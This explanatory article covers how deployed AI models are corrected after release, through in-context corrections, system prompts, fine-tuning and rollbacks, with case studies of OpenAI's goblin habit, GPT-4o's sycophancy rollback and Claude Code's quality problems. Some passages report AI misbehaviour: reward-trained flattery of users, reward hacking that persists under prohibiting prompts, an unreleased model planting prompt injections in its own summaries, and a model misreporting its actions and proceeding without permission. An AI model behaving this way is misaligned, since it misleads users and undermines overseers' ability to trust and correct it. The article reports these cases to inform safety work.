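# Learning from corrections after release: frozen weights in deployed AI models

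## How AI models are corrected before and after release

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It reads the text so far, computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one and adds it to the text. It computes these probabilities using a very large set of numbers called weights. The developer sets the weights by training the model and, for nearly all models now in public use, freezes them before release, meaning that they no longer change. A person who tells a released model that it has made a mistake will often get a better answer, but the correction changes only the text that the model is reading. The weights stay the same, so the model may well repeat the mistake when someone else asks the same question.

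Developers correct faults found after release by rewriting the standing instructions that go with every conversation, keeping notes for later sessions, filtering the model's output, or training another version. These methods differ considerably in which users they reach and how long they last. They also differ in how much of the testing done before release still applies, which makes maintaining a product a matter of AI safety as well.

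### From training to release

Training starts from random weights and gradually adjusts them until the model's outputs come close to what the developer wants. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, defines learning as this updating of weights. It happens in stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next token over a very large collection of text, and each error leads to a small adjustment. The developer then continues with narrower material, for instance by fine-tuning the model on examples of good answers or by using reinforcement learning, which scores the model's outputs and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Anthropic describes this order for its model Claude Sonnet 5.5, released in September 2026, which learned to use language in pretraining and was then trained further.

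During training, the developer saves copies of the weights, called checkpoints, and chooses one as the candidate for release. The developer freezes it, evaluates what it can do and how it behaves when people try to misuse it, and releases it if the results are good enough. Otherwise, the developer trains it further and tests it again. Correcting the model at this stage is convenient because no customer depends on its behaviour yet.

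An update that improves a model in most ways can still make it worse in others. A post on OpenAI's developer forum, *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*, quotes the company's 2023 explanation that the new model had improved on most measurements but might perform worse on some tasks, so customers could stay on a named older version.

### What developers say they keep fixed

In April 2024, users complained that Claude 3 had become worse since its launch. Jason Clinton of Anthropic replied in a statement that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his blog. "The model file never changes and is immutable once loaded," Clinton wrote. He said that tens of thousands of identical servers were loading the same frozen copy and running the same software, and that Anthropic had not changed the temperature, a setting that controls how random the choice of each token is.

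According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, each model identifier refers to one fixed version, and the company releases an updated model under a new identifier rather than changing the weights or configuration behind an existing one. But the surrounding software can change, including the software that routes requests, the classifiers that screen for unsafe content and the code that picks tokens, and Anthropic warns that such changes occasionally produce small differences in behaviour. OpenAI similarly offers "snapshots", described on its *GPT-6 Astra* documentation page, which let customers keep using one version of a model so that its behaviour stays consistent. Google Cloud also provides "auto-updated aliases" that always point to the latest stable Gemini model, so the weights a customer uses can change even if the customer's code does not.

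A model's behaviour can change even when its weights do not. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* traces a run of poor answers in August and September 2025 to three infrastructure bugs. One sent requests to servers configured for a different context length, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Another occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so a question in English might get a reply containing Thai characters. During those weeks Willison, in *Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 degraded quality*, recorded a 56.5-hour decline in Claude Opus 4.1 after a faulty software upgrade, and remarked that complaints about declining model quality often turn out to be unfounded.

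Some unfounded complaints that a model has got worse may come from a change in the users. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 1,260,967 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two models without knowing which models they are. They kept only pairs in which both model versions were fixed. For the same unchanged pair, the share of votes calling both answers bad rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose among votes cast by the same person. A complaint that a model has declined is therefore weak evidence that anyone changed its weights, although Clinton's statement is still the company's own account of its servers.

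### The gap between telling and training

Write θ for the weights of a model, x for a request and y for an answer. The model defines a probability for each possible answer:

π_θ(y | x)

Now let c be a correction that a user types into the conversation. The text a model reads before it answers is its context, and c is now part of it, so the probabilities become

π_θ(y | x, c)

Both expressions use the same weights θ. Adding c is an in-context correction, which works only while that text is present. If c is removed, for example by opening a new conversation, the model returns to exactly π_θ(y | x).

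Suppose that a country lets businesses write off small equipment in the year of purchase, that it has raised the limit from 500 to 800 euros, and that a model still gives 500. Call the right answer y*. The model might give y* with probability 0.10 when a user simply asks, and with probability 0.95 when the context also contains the new rule. (The numbers are invented, like the rule.) The gap is the difference:

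π_θ(y* | x, c) − π_θ(y* | x) = 0.85

Everything the user gained by explaining the rule lies in that 0.85, and all of it goes when c goes.

Training closes the gap by replacing θ with new weights θ′, which should meet two conditions. On questions about the write-off, π_θ′(y* | x) should be close to 0.95 without c in the context. On every unrelated request z, π_θ′(y | z) should stay close to π_θ(y | z); otherwise, the developer has fixed the tax answer but damaged something else. The second condition is much harder to check because the number of possible unrelated requests is unlimited.

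Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, start from the same division: a model is "trained once and frozen", and whatever a prompt achieves is gone when the task is over. Their experiment shows that θ′ need not come from training in the usual sense. They gave an open model with 27 billion weights its own graded answers to mathematics problems and a programming session in which it could read and overwrite those weights, but they blocked the ordinary methods of training. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models of the same family made no edit or broke themselves. The software around the model still tested each of these edits on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. It is disputed whether a lasting correction needs new weights at all, because a good enough system of notes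 might supply c every time.

### One tax rule, six routes

An accountant notices the wrong limit and types in the correct one, 800. The model then uses 800, but only in that conversation. If the conversation outgrows the model's context (1,050,000 tokens for GPT-6 Astra), the correction may drop out of it before the accountant has finished.

Many products also have a memory store, a set of notes kept outside the model. For example, the software saves "equipment write-off limit is 800 euros" and adds it to the context in a later session. Transformer explains that Claude's apparent memory of a user comes from a separate database that the model can consult, while its weights don't change. A note helps only if the software retrieves it, and a question about "expensing a laptop" may not bring up a note filed under "equipment".

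The developer can put the rule in the system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of every conversation in a product. The change quickly reaches all the product's users. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 22 January 2026 the company updated the system prompt for GPT-5.2 Instant to make its default personality more conversational. This method suits a change of tone or a single tax limit better than thousands of tax limits, because every instruction takes up context in every conversation, even when it is irrelevant.

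An output filter is separate software that inspects each answer and blocks or alters it before the user sees it. A filter could catch answers that put "500 euros" next to "write-off", but π_θ is unchanged, so the model would keep producing the wrong figure. The filter would also catch some correct sentences, such as an accurate statement of the old limit.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. Someone prepares examples in which the question appears in many wordings with 800 as the answer, and trains a copy of the model on them. A variant that needs less computation leaves the main weights frozen and trains an adapter, a small set of added weights that works with them. Some developers let customers fine-tune models themselves, but OpenAI is phasing this out. According to its *Deprecations*, OpenAI closed self-serve fine-tuning to organisations new to it on 7 May 2026, and existing customers will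 lose the ability to start new jobs on 6 January 2027. GPT-6 Astra does not support fine-tuning through OpenAI's public interface.

Last, the developer can train its next model on the corrected rule. Users get the correction when they move to the new release, which they don't all do at once. OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, unless safety or legal compliance requires a faster retirement, so the model trained on the 500-euro rule and the one trained on the 800-euro rule may both be in service for half a year. If the new release turns out badly, the developer can return to the old one, which is called a rollback, as long as the old weights still exist. Anthropic has committed to keeping the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists.

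The times in the table are rough, and leave out any testing that a developer adds.

| Route | Whom it reaches | How long it lasts | How fast it acts | Who can apply it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation | One user, in one conversation | Until the conversation ends or the text drops out of the context | At once | Any user | Start a new conversation |
| Memory store | One user, or a group sharing the store | Until someone deletes the note | At the next retrieval | The user or the product's operator | Delete or edit the note |
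| System prompt | All users of one product | While the instruction stands | Minutes to hours | The developer, or a company building on the model | Restore the earlier prompt |
| Output filter | Everyone whose answers pass through it | While the filter runs | Hours to days | Whoever operates the service | Switch it off |
| Fine-tuning | Users of the retrained copy | While that copy is in use, unless later training erases the change | Hours to days | The developer, and customers where the developer allows it | Remove the adapter or reload an earlier checkpoint |
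| New release | Everyone who moves to the new version | As long as that version is in use | Weeks to months | The developer | Roll back to the earlier release |

### Why developers freeze the weights

The oldest reason for freezing a deployed model's weights is catastrophic forgetting, the loss of earlier abilities when a network learns something new. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen taught a small network to add one to single digits, then taught it to add two. After one round of training on adding two, it could no longer add one. This happens because the same weights serve many purposes, and training moves them in whatever direction helps with the new material.

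Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, reproduced the effect in a language model with two million weights. They trained it in turn on adding numbers, reversing digits, sorting digits and a second kind of addition, and its accuracy on each earlier task collapsed as it learned the next. They then added a second term to the quantity that training tries to reduce:

L_total = L_new + λ · L_replay

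L_new measures error on the new task, L_replay measures error on examples of the old tasks, and λ sets how much the old tasks count. The researchers did not have to store old examples, because the model could generate them before learning each new task. With this replay, the model stopped forgetting the old tasks. But a model's size still limits how much it can learn. A model with six million weights, trained on 100 billion tokens, was too small to do well in both English and Spanish, and each gain in one language made the other worse.

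Commercial training seems to cause less forgetting than the classic experiments would suggest. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after further training in almost 30 combinations of model and method. The study counted individual questions that a model had answered correctly before and got wrong afterwards, adjusting for lucky guesses, because an average score can stay the same when a model loses one fact and gains another. Losses were mostly low to moderate, and the worst were in culture and general knowledge, which includes facts such as a tax limit. The risk of forgetting is a good reason to test each update, but a rather poor reason never to update. It is a stronger objection to letting a model learn from every conversation as it happens, because nobody has mixed in the old material or checked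 the result.

Users may also teach a model the wrong thing on purpose. Transformer argues that if a model updated its weights on every piece of feedback, bad actors could easily make it racist, and even well-meaning users would probably wear away its original training. The article doesn't test this claim, but the tax example supports the worry. If someone lies to a frozen model that the limit is 8,000 euros, only that conversation is affected, but if the model updated its shared weights from user feedback, the same lie could affect the answers given to every other customer.

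The third consideration is retesting. Evaluations of θ do not automatically hold for θ′, so each change of weights calls for new ones. Even for changes that leave the weights alone, Anthropic ordinarily runs benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements, has engineers do spot checks, and tries the change with a small group before general deployment. These checks missed the three bugs of 2025. Anthropic has not said what this work costs, but a developer that changed its weights daily would have to repeat it daily or test less thoroughly.

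Finally, a service with millions of users runs on many machines, and its developer wants the same quality of answer from all of them. Anthropic serves Claude on three families of chips, each with its own quirks, so consistency is hard even with one set of weights. Frozen weights can be copied to any number of servers, and when something goes wrong, engineers can rule out the model file as the cause. The same is true of models that run on customers' own devices. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) calls a released model "frozen twice over" because new training could damage what the model already knows and would also change the exact file that benchmark reports and certifications refer to. The paper proposes a way to avoid changing the file. Many released models store each weight coarsely, as one of sixteen levels, and the method trains small adjustments in the space between those levels. On a set of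 questions about obscure facts, the adjusted model answered 78 to 88% of those that the released model could not. The certification would still match the file, but the adjusted model would no longer give the same answers as the model that was certified.

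## OpenAI's goblin references: a fault patched by instruction

Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI's models increasingly used goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. OpenAI found the cause in its own training process and removed it. By then GPT-5.5 was already in training, so the company gave that model a written instruction not to mention the creatures. The fault was trivial, but the case is useful because OpenAI tried both changing the training and adding an instruction, and because uses of a word are easy to count. Most of the figures in this section come from OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), published on 29 April.

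### Tracing the habit to a reward

After the launch of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI looked into its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had seen a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked colleagues to check for both words. ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The increases didn't look especially alarming at the time.

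With GPT-5.4, a few months later, staff and users noticed a bigger increase. At the time, ChatGPT let users choose a personality, which was set by a system prompt. The prompt for the "Nerdy" personality asked for a playful mentor who enjoys the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate per response in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt explained some of this, but the habit also seemed to grow from one release to the next, which made OpenAI suspect the training behind the personality.

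OpenAI had used reinforcement learning to train the model in the Nerdy style, with a reward that scored how well each output fitted it. Staff used Codex, the company's coding agent, to compare training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that did not. In 76.2% of the datasets they audited, the Nerdy reward tended to be higher for outputs with either word, which nobody had intended.

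The comparison controls for the task but not for the rest of the answer. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, so some of the extra score may be due to the jokes around the word. *Not X, but When* (2026), a study of a writing tic in Mandarin, more strictly compares each answer's score with those of minimally edited versions, which makes it easier to attribute a difference in score to the tic. OpenAI's explanation hardly depends on this distinction, because reinforcement learning would have made the word more common whether the reward was for the goblin or for the surrounding jokes.

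### How the habit spread beyond Nerdy

The reason lies in how this kind of training works. The model produces an answer y to a request x under a system prompt s, the reward scores the answer, and the training software moves the weights θ by an amount roughly proportional to

(R(y) − b) · ∇_θ log π_θ(y | x, s)

Here R(y) is the reward, b is the average reward for answers to the same request, and the last factor is the direction in which to move the weights to make y more likely. The reward is usually one number for the whole answer. If a playful answer scores above average, the update makes everything in it more likely, including a goblin reference that didn't raise the score. OpenAI applied the reward only when s was the Nerdy prompt, but the update changed θ, which the model uses under every other prompt too.

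To see whether the habit was spreading in this way, OpenAI tracked creature words during training both with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, if the share of answers with a goblin doubled from 4% to 8% with the prompt, it might also have doubled from 0.1% to 0.2% without it.

OpenAI says the habit can also spread through training examples. For example, a user might ask why a program crashes every night, and the model, under the Nerdy prompt, might blame a goblin in the scheduler. If that answer gets a high reward, similar answers become more common among the outputs the model generates during training. OpenAI then reuses some of those outputs as examples of good answers in fine-tuning. The model trained on them mentions goblins more readily, and its own outputs may become examples in turn. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning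 data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". Mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons turned out to be part of the same habit, while most mentions of frogs were legitimate.

The case prompted a controlled experiment on when a habit spreads. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, fine-tuned two small open models on four habits, one of which was to work the word "goblin" into every answer. They trained a separate copy for each of 15 system prompts, 120 in all, and tested each copy under the other prompts as well. Habits learned under "You are a helpful assistant" spread widely, while those learned under some other prompts stayed largely confined to the training prompt. Habits generally stayed more confined when the training prompt shifted the model's internal activity, measured before training, further from its default state.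 The correlation was 0.72 for one model and 0.59 for the other. A developer therefore can't assume that a habit rewarded under one personality will stay confined to it, although it may.

In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues first trained the goblin habit with no system prompt, then trained it again under particular prompts. The habit was then 4.8 percentage points more common under its training prompt than under the others, compared with 63.5 points when they skipped the first stage. Reusing goblin-filled answers as general training examples could plausibly have had a similar effect at OpenAI. But the models in the experiment had 4 and 8 billion weights and learned the habit by imitation, without a reward. OpenAI's account doesn't include a training run that removed only the Nerdy reward, so it is unclear how much of the habit's spread came from the shared weights and how much from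 the reused examples.

### Too late for GPT-5.5

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and creature words became less common in GPT-5.4 Thinking. Retiring the personality did not change the model's weights; ChatGPT only stopped sending the prompt that brought out the habit most strongly. A third of goblin mentions had come from responses generated without that prompt.

To fix the fault in training, OpenAI removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered examples containing creature words out of the training data. These changes could help only models that had not yet gone through the affected training. GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though OpenAI never offered Nerdy with it.

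OpenAI employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex. OpenAI added a line to the instructions that Codex sends to the model, rather than delaying the release to retrain the model on the cleaned data, which would have been a lot of work to fix a minor fault. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* recounts that GPT-5.5 came out in late April, the week before OpenAI explained the habit.

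### What the instruction can and cannot do

OpenAI publishes the source code of Codex's command-line version, so outsiders soon found the instruction. Gizmodo's *'Never Talk About Goblins'* reproduces the line, which appears twice and forbids the model to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless this is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's query. Like the tax rule the accountant typed in, it is an in-context correction, but the developer supplies it in every session.

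GPT-5.5 also runs in products that don't send this line. Barron Roth, a Google employee, posted logs from GPT-5.5 agents in OpenClaw, a separate piece of agent software. At least one agent had written "goblin" several times in a day, apparently where a person might write "thingy". Arena, the company behind the comparison site Chatbot Arena, published a chart of creature words in successive GPT models. In a post quoted in *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, the company said it had no instruction against gremlins and so got to see GPT-5.5 "run free".

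Even in Codex, a user can remove the instruction. OpenAI published a command for anyone who wanted the creatures back. It copies GPT-5.5's instructions from a file on the user's computer, deletes every line that contains "goblins", and starts Codex with the rest. The user doesn't need access to the weights or any training data. Removing this instruction is harmless, but similar code would remove any safeguard that consisted only of a sentence in an editable file. Users could not undo the fix this way if OpenAI had instead trained the model without the faulty reward.

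An instruction may also fail while it is in place. Zhao and colleagues trained a small model to accept harmful requests, which raised its acceptance rate from 0% to 100% when it had no system prompt. With a system prompt telling it to refuse such requests, it still accepted 26.2% of them, while the original model accepted none. This was only one model, and it had learned the fault completely, so GPT-5.5 may well follow instructions better. OpenAI's account doesn't compare how often Codex mentions goblins with and without the instruction, so nobody outside the company can tell how well the instruction works.

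*Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a forum post reporting an hour of experiments, is the closest thing to an outside test. It compares answers given with no system prompt to answers given with the Codex prompt, in batches of ten. When asked for a favourite word beginning with "g" and ending in "n", GPT-5.2 answered "goblin" eight times without the Codex prompt and never with it. But when asked for a creature beginning with "g", GPT-5.4 never answered "goblin" without the prompt and did so three times with it. Those three answers may not have broken the instruction, since a goblin is arguably relevant to the question. With so few answers, some of these differences are probably due to chance.

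Asked whether goblins were good or bad, GPT-5.5 answered "bad" ten times out of ten with no prompt and "good" ten times out of ten with the Codex prompt. The prompt contains much more than the ban on goblins, so the ban may not be the cause. Either way, instructions for a coding tool reversed the model's answer to a question unrelated to coding, an effect few developers would think to check for.

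GPT-5.5, the model with the worst habit, never mentioned a goblin when answering the post's questions about words, animals and fantasy, with or without the Codex prompt. The post took this as evidence that the habit did not come from training on human ratings, since such a habit should have shown up in the answers. OpenAI later traced the goblins to a reward after all. The habit had appeared in looser and longer exchanges, so a tester who relied on short, direct questions would have missed it in GPT-5.5. One reader replied to the post that, after they asked ChatGPT for a wry sense of humour and praised its first goblin, goblins turned up every other turn.

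### Later models

Any model that OpenAI trained from the start on the corrected rewards and data should mention creatures less. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a count for any model after GPT-5.5, so the evidence is indirect. *Using GPT-6*, OpenAI's guide for developers, says that GPT-6 Astra "may use recurring phrases across sessions" and suggests a prompt to suppress them. The prompt lists "delve", "leverage", "genuinely" and several stock constructions, but no creatures. If goblins were still common enough to annoy customers, they would probably be on that list. This is weak evidence, though, because the list is only a starting point and OpenAI may still be suppressing creatures in its own products.

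Another habit has clearly lasted. In April the Codex instructions also told GPT-5.5 not to write sentences of the form "I will do X, not Y", and the suggested prompt for GPT-6 Astra still warns against "X, not Y". OpenAI has published what caused the goblin references and how it fixed them in training. It seems not to have done so for this construction, which it still asks developers to handle by instruction. New habits also appear. TechSpot's *Newer AI models are swearing more, and it usually means they're failing* (2026) reports that models swear mostly when they are stuck. Such a habit may be worth keeping, because it helps people reading the logs notice that something has gone wrong.

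### From goblins to serious faults

The goblin references were very easy to detect, because OpenAI could search for the word across all of ChatGPT's responses and sort the results by personality. Even so, the company took from November until after the launch of GPT-5.4 to find the cause, and by then the next model was in training. Deception can't be found by searching for a word, so tracing it to a particular reward would probably take longer, and more models might start training in the meantime.

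Rewards can spread worse habits in the same way. Zhao and colleagues cite earlier work on reward hacking, or earning a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. In that work, models that learned to do this under one system prompt kept doing it under others, including prompts that explicitly prohibited it. An instruction that removes three quarters of the goblins is good enough for most purposes, but preventing only three quarters of a model's lies about its work is not, especially if users can delete the instruction.

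Faults can also pass from one run of a model to the next without training. Gizmodo's *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026) summarises six incidents that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. During long tasks, a model often writes a summary of its work so that a fresh instance can carry on. In 27 cases during training, an unreleased model put what amounted to prompt injections, text that steers whichever model reads it, into its own summaries. The goblin references needed a round of fine-tuning to spread from one model to another, but an instruction in a summary takes effect as soon as the next instance reads it, and freezing the weights does not prevent this. OpenAI published the incidents under a new policy of reporting such behaviour quickly, whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated" it, whereas it had waited to report the goblin references until it could give both a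 cause and a repair.

OpenAI handled a serious fault in another finished model differently. It cancelled the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had regressed on deception and on seeking authorisation, according to Pearl (2026) in *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety*, which draws on Wall Street Journal reporting. The model wasn't always honest about which actions it had taken. It also continued with tasks without asking permission, and at times used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. OpenAI could have written a system prompt line telling the model to be honest and ask first as quickly as it wrote the one about goblins, but it withheld the model instead. It could do so without disrupting anyone's work because no customer was using the model yet.

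## The GPT-4o rollback and the Claude Code faults

In April 2025 OpenAI updated the weights of GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, without changing the product's name. The update made the model flatter its users at a time when about 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI restored an earlier set of weights within days. A year later Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, got worse for more than six weeks without any reported change to the weights of its models. A fixed model version would therefore have prevented only the ChatGPT problem.

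### A reward for pleasing the user

OpenAI's fuller account is *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Between GPT-4o's launch in May 2024 and the following spring, OpenAI released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness, all under the name GPT-4o. Each update involved further training, often combining many small adjustments that staff had tested separately.

The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery.

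A simple version of the arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose that training scores each answer by a weighted sum of two rewards:

R = w_main · R_main + w_thumbs · R_thumbs

In an example with invented numbers, a user asks about a weak business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.4 on the thumbs reward, and a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If only the main reward counts, the candid answer wins by 0.2. With w_main = 0.7 and w_thumbs = 0.3, the candid answer gets 0.68 and the flattering one 0.69, so training now favours flattery even though the main reward scores haven't changed.

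In *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, Lambert (2025) infers that OpenAI had trained a separate model to predict users' clicks, and that the reward based on those predictions was too easy to raise. He also repeats a suggestion that flattery probably results when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answer, as users do when they click thumbs-up. Developers face similar risks whenever they take rewards from users' behaviour, as the makers of the coding tool Cursor do when they retrain its model every few hours.

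### What the tests missed

OpenAI's evaluations of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good. Its safety evaluations mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. In an A/B test, a small number of users got the new version while the rest kept the old one. Those who got the new version seemed to like it. They were also more likely to come back daily, according to four employees interviewed for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025).

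None of these tests measured flattery. OpenAI's published principles for its models already discouraged it, and Anthropic had built a test for it in 2022, but OpenAI's release process did not include one. The A/B test was also badly suited to finding this fault because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and OpenAI had trained the model partly to get thumbs-up clicks.

Some expert testers had doubts, though the two accounts differ on how specific they were. According to OpenAI, some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to validate users and set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Either way, OpenAI had to weigh these doubts against favourable numbers. It launched the update,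 and later called this the wrong decision.

Users had little chance of working out what had changed. OpenAI announced on 25 April that GPT-4o was better at deciding when to save memories and at solving scientific problems, and that subtle changes made it "more proactive" in conversation.

### From a new prompt to a rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Complaints started almost at once. One user mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", and ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as it should. OpenAI changed the system prompt late that night.

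Simon Willison obtained the wording from before and after the change and published it in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt told the model to try to match the user's "vibe", and the new one told it to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery". An OpenAI employee described the new instruction as an antidote to an earlier prompt that had gone wrong. OpenAI later confirmed that the old phrase had not caused the sycophancy and that the new prompt was a temporary workaround. Like the instruction against goblins, the new prompt could reach every conversation quickly, but the weights still made the model prone to flattery.

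On Monday OpenAI started replacing the new weights with an earlier version. The rollback took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems.

Rollback depends on having kept the earlier weights. Training changes the weights in many small steps:

θ_(t+1) = θ_t + Δ_t

A developer would need a record of every weight change Δ to recover the starting weights from the final ones, and that record would be far larger than one copy of the weights. Training the model to stop flattering people would produce a third set of weights, which the developer would have to test from the beginning. A saved checkpoint avoids both problems, so a developer that updates its model continually has to keep saving checkpoints and know which was the last good one.

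An earlier version can have the same fault in a milder form. OpenAI returned to its late March update, which staff called GG. It was one of the recent updates that Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had publicly criticized as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback restores a whole set of weights, so the company could not keep those gains and remove only the sycophancy.

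GG then remained ChatGPT's default until August, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5. The two reporters found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporting doesn't tie the cases to particular versions, so it can't show what a rollback to an older one would have prevented.

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour such as sycophancy as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence was testers' impressions. Its earlier, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. It also promised users a choice of default personalities. ChatGPT later offered several, including Nerdy, whose training reward produced the goblin references.

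In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew another version, of o4-mini, less than a week after deploying it. OpenAI had meant to improve the length of the model's answers, but automated monitoring showed a rise in flagged content. Such monitoring can detect drift, a change in behaviour away from what a developer tested, without waiting for users to complain.

### Three changes to Claude Code

A coding agent sends its model much more than the user's request. Claude Code is a harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools, memory and settings. With each request x, it sends a system prompt s and the history h of the session, and sets an effort level e, which affects how long the model reasons before it answers. The probability of an answer y is therefore

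π_θ(y | s, h, x; e)

Between March and April 2026, Anthropic changed e, h and s in turn. Its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* details the changes and confirms that the API, through which developers call the models directly, was unaffected. The update does not mention the weights, but InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that they did not change, which fits Anthropic's policy of never changing the weights behind an existing model identifier.

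On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes reasoned for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly worse results much faster. Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic made the setting easier to find, but most people kept the default, and on 7 April the company reversed the change.

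The next fault was a bug. The model's reasoning normally stays in the session's history, so the model can refer back to why it made an edit. Anthropic also temporarily caches a processed copy of the history, which makes the next request cheaper and faster. After an hour without activity, the cache expires and the system has to process the whole history again. On 26 March, Anthropic tried to reduce this reprocessing by removing old reasoning once, when a user returned to an idle session. Instead, the software removed it on every turn for the rest of the session, keeping only the latest block of reasoning.

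Claude Code then kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and became forgetful and repetitive. The changing history also stopped matching the cache, which probably explains why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews and several kinds of test. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments inside Anthropic made it harder to reproduce. Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause and released a fix on 10 April. When Anthropic later had its own models review the faulty code, with enough of the surrounding code, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

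On 16 April Anthropic released Opus 4.7, which tends to write at length, and added a length limit to Claude Code's system prompt. The limit was 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final answer, unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had found no harm. After the complaints, Anthropic ran a wider set of evaluations, removing lines of the prompt to see what each one did. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limit on 20 April.

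The 3% figure covers only one of the three changes, on one evaluation, and Anthropic published no figure for the other two. The chief executive of the security company TrustedSec told Forbes that it had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but that figure combines defects, security problems and completed tasks. Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the agent had moved from researching before it acted to editing straight away. InfoQ notes that the symptoms Laurenzo described closely fit Anthropic's three causes, although the company did not confirm every claim.

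The changes affected different users at different times, so the reports seemed inconsistent. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the reports from the usual variation in feedback. This is difficult because users also complain more over time about models that have not changed, as Chen and colleagues found. GPT-4o's flattery was much easier to recognise because it reached ChatGPT's users within two days and anyone could see it in a single answer.

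OpenAI made a similar mistake with an effort setting. On 10 January 2026, it shortened two of the thinking-time settings for GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT and accidentally shortened a third, Extended, which it restored on 4 February.

### Complaints about Anthropic's account

Many users were angry about how long Anthropic took to acknowledge the problem. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company at first implied nothing was wrong, then said it had made changes to reduce delays and respond to feedback. On 16 April, *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (Axios, 2026) reported that Anthropic acknowledged lowering the default effort but denied that a shortage of computing power was the reason. A week later the company published the three causes of the problem and told Nolan it had documented them "in full".

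A Claude Code user who publishes as arknill accepts the three causes but calls the account half the truth, partly because it omits ways in which Opus 4.7 was worse than Opus 4.6. For example, in Anthropic's own tests of finding details in very long texts, the score at 256,000 tokens fell from 91.9% to 59.2%. This is a serious loss for some users, but it differs from the three causes because Opus 4.7 has its own identifier, Anthropic published the lower score, and customers could stay on Opus 4.6.

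The complaint about records is stronger. arknill searched all 3,285 lines of Claude Code's public changelog and found no mention of the bug, its repair, the word limit or its removal. Users could see that their results had changed but could not look up why. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, release riskier changes gradually, and have more of its staff use the public version. These measures should catch more faults before release, but they do not commit the company to publishing each change to the prompt. arknill also says the effort setting returned to normal on 21 April, two weeks later than the date Anthropic gives.

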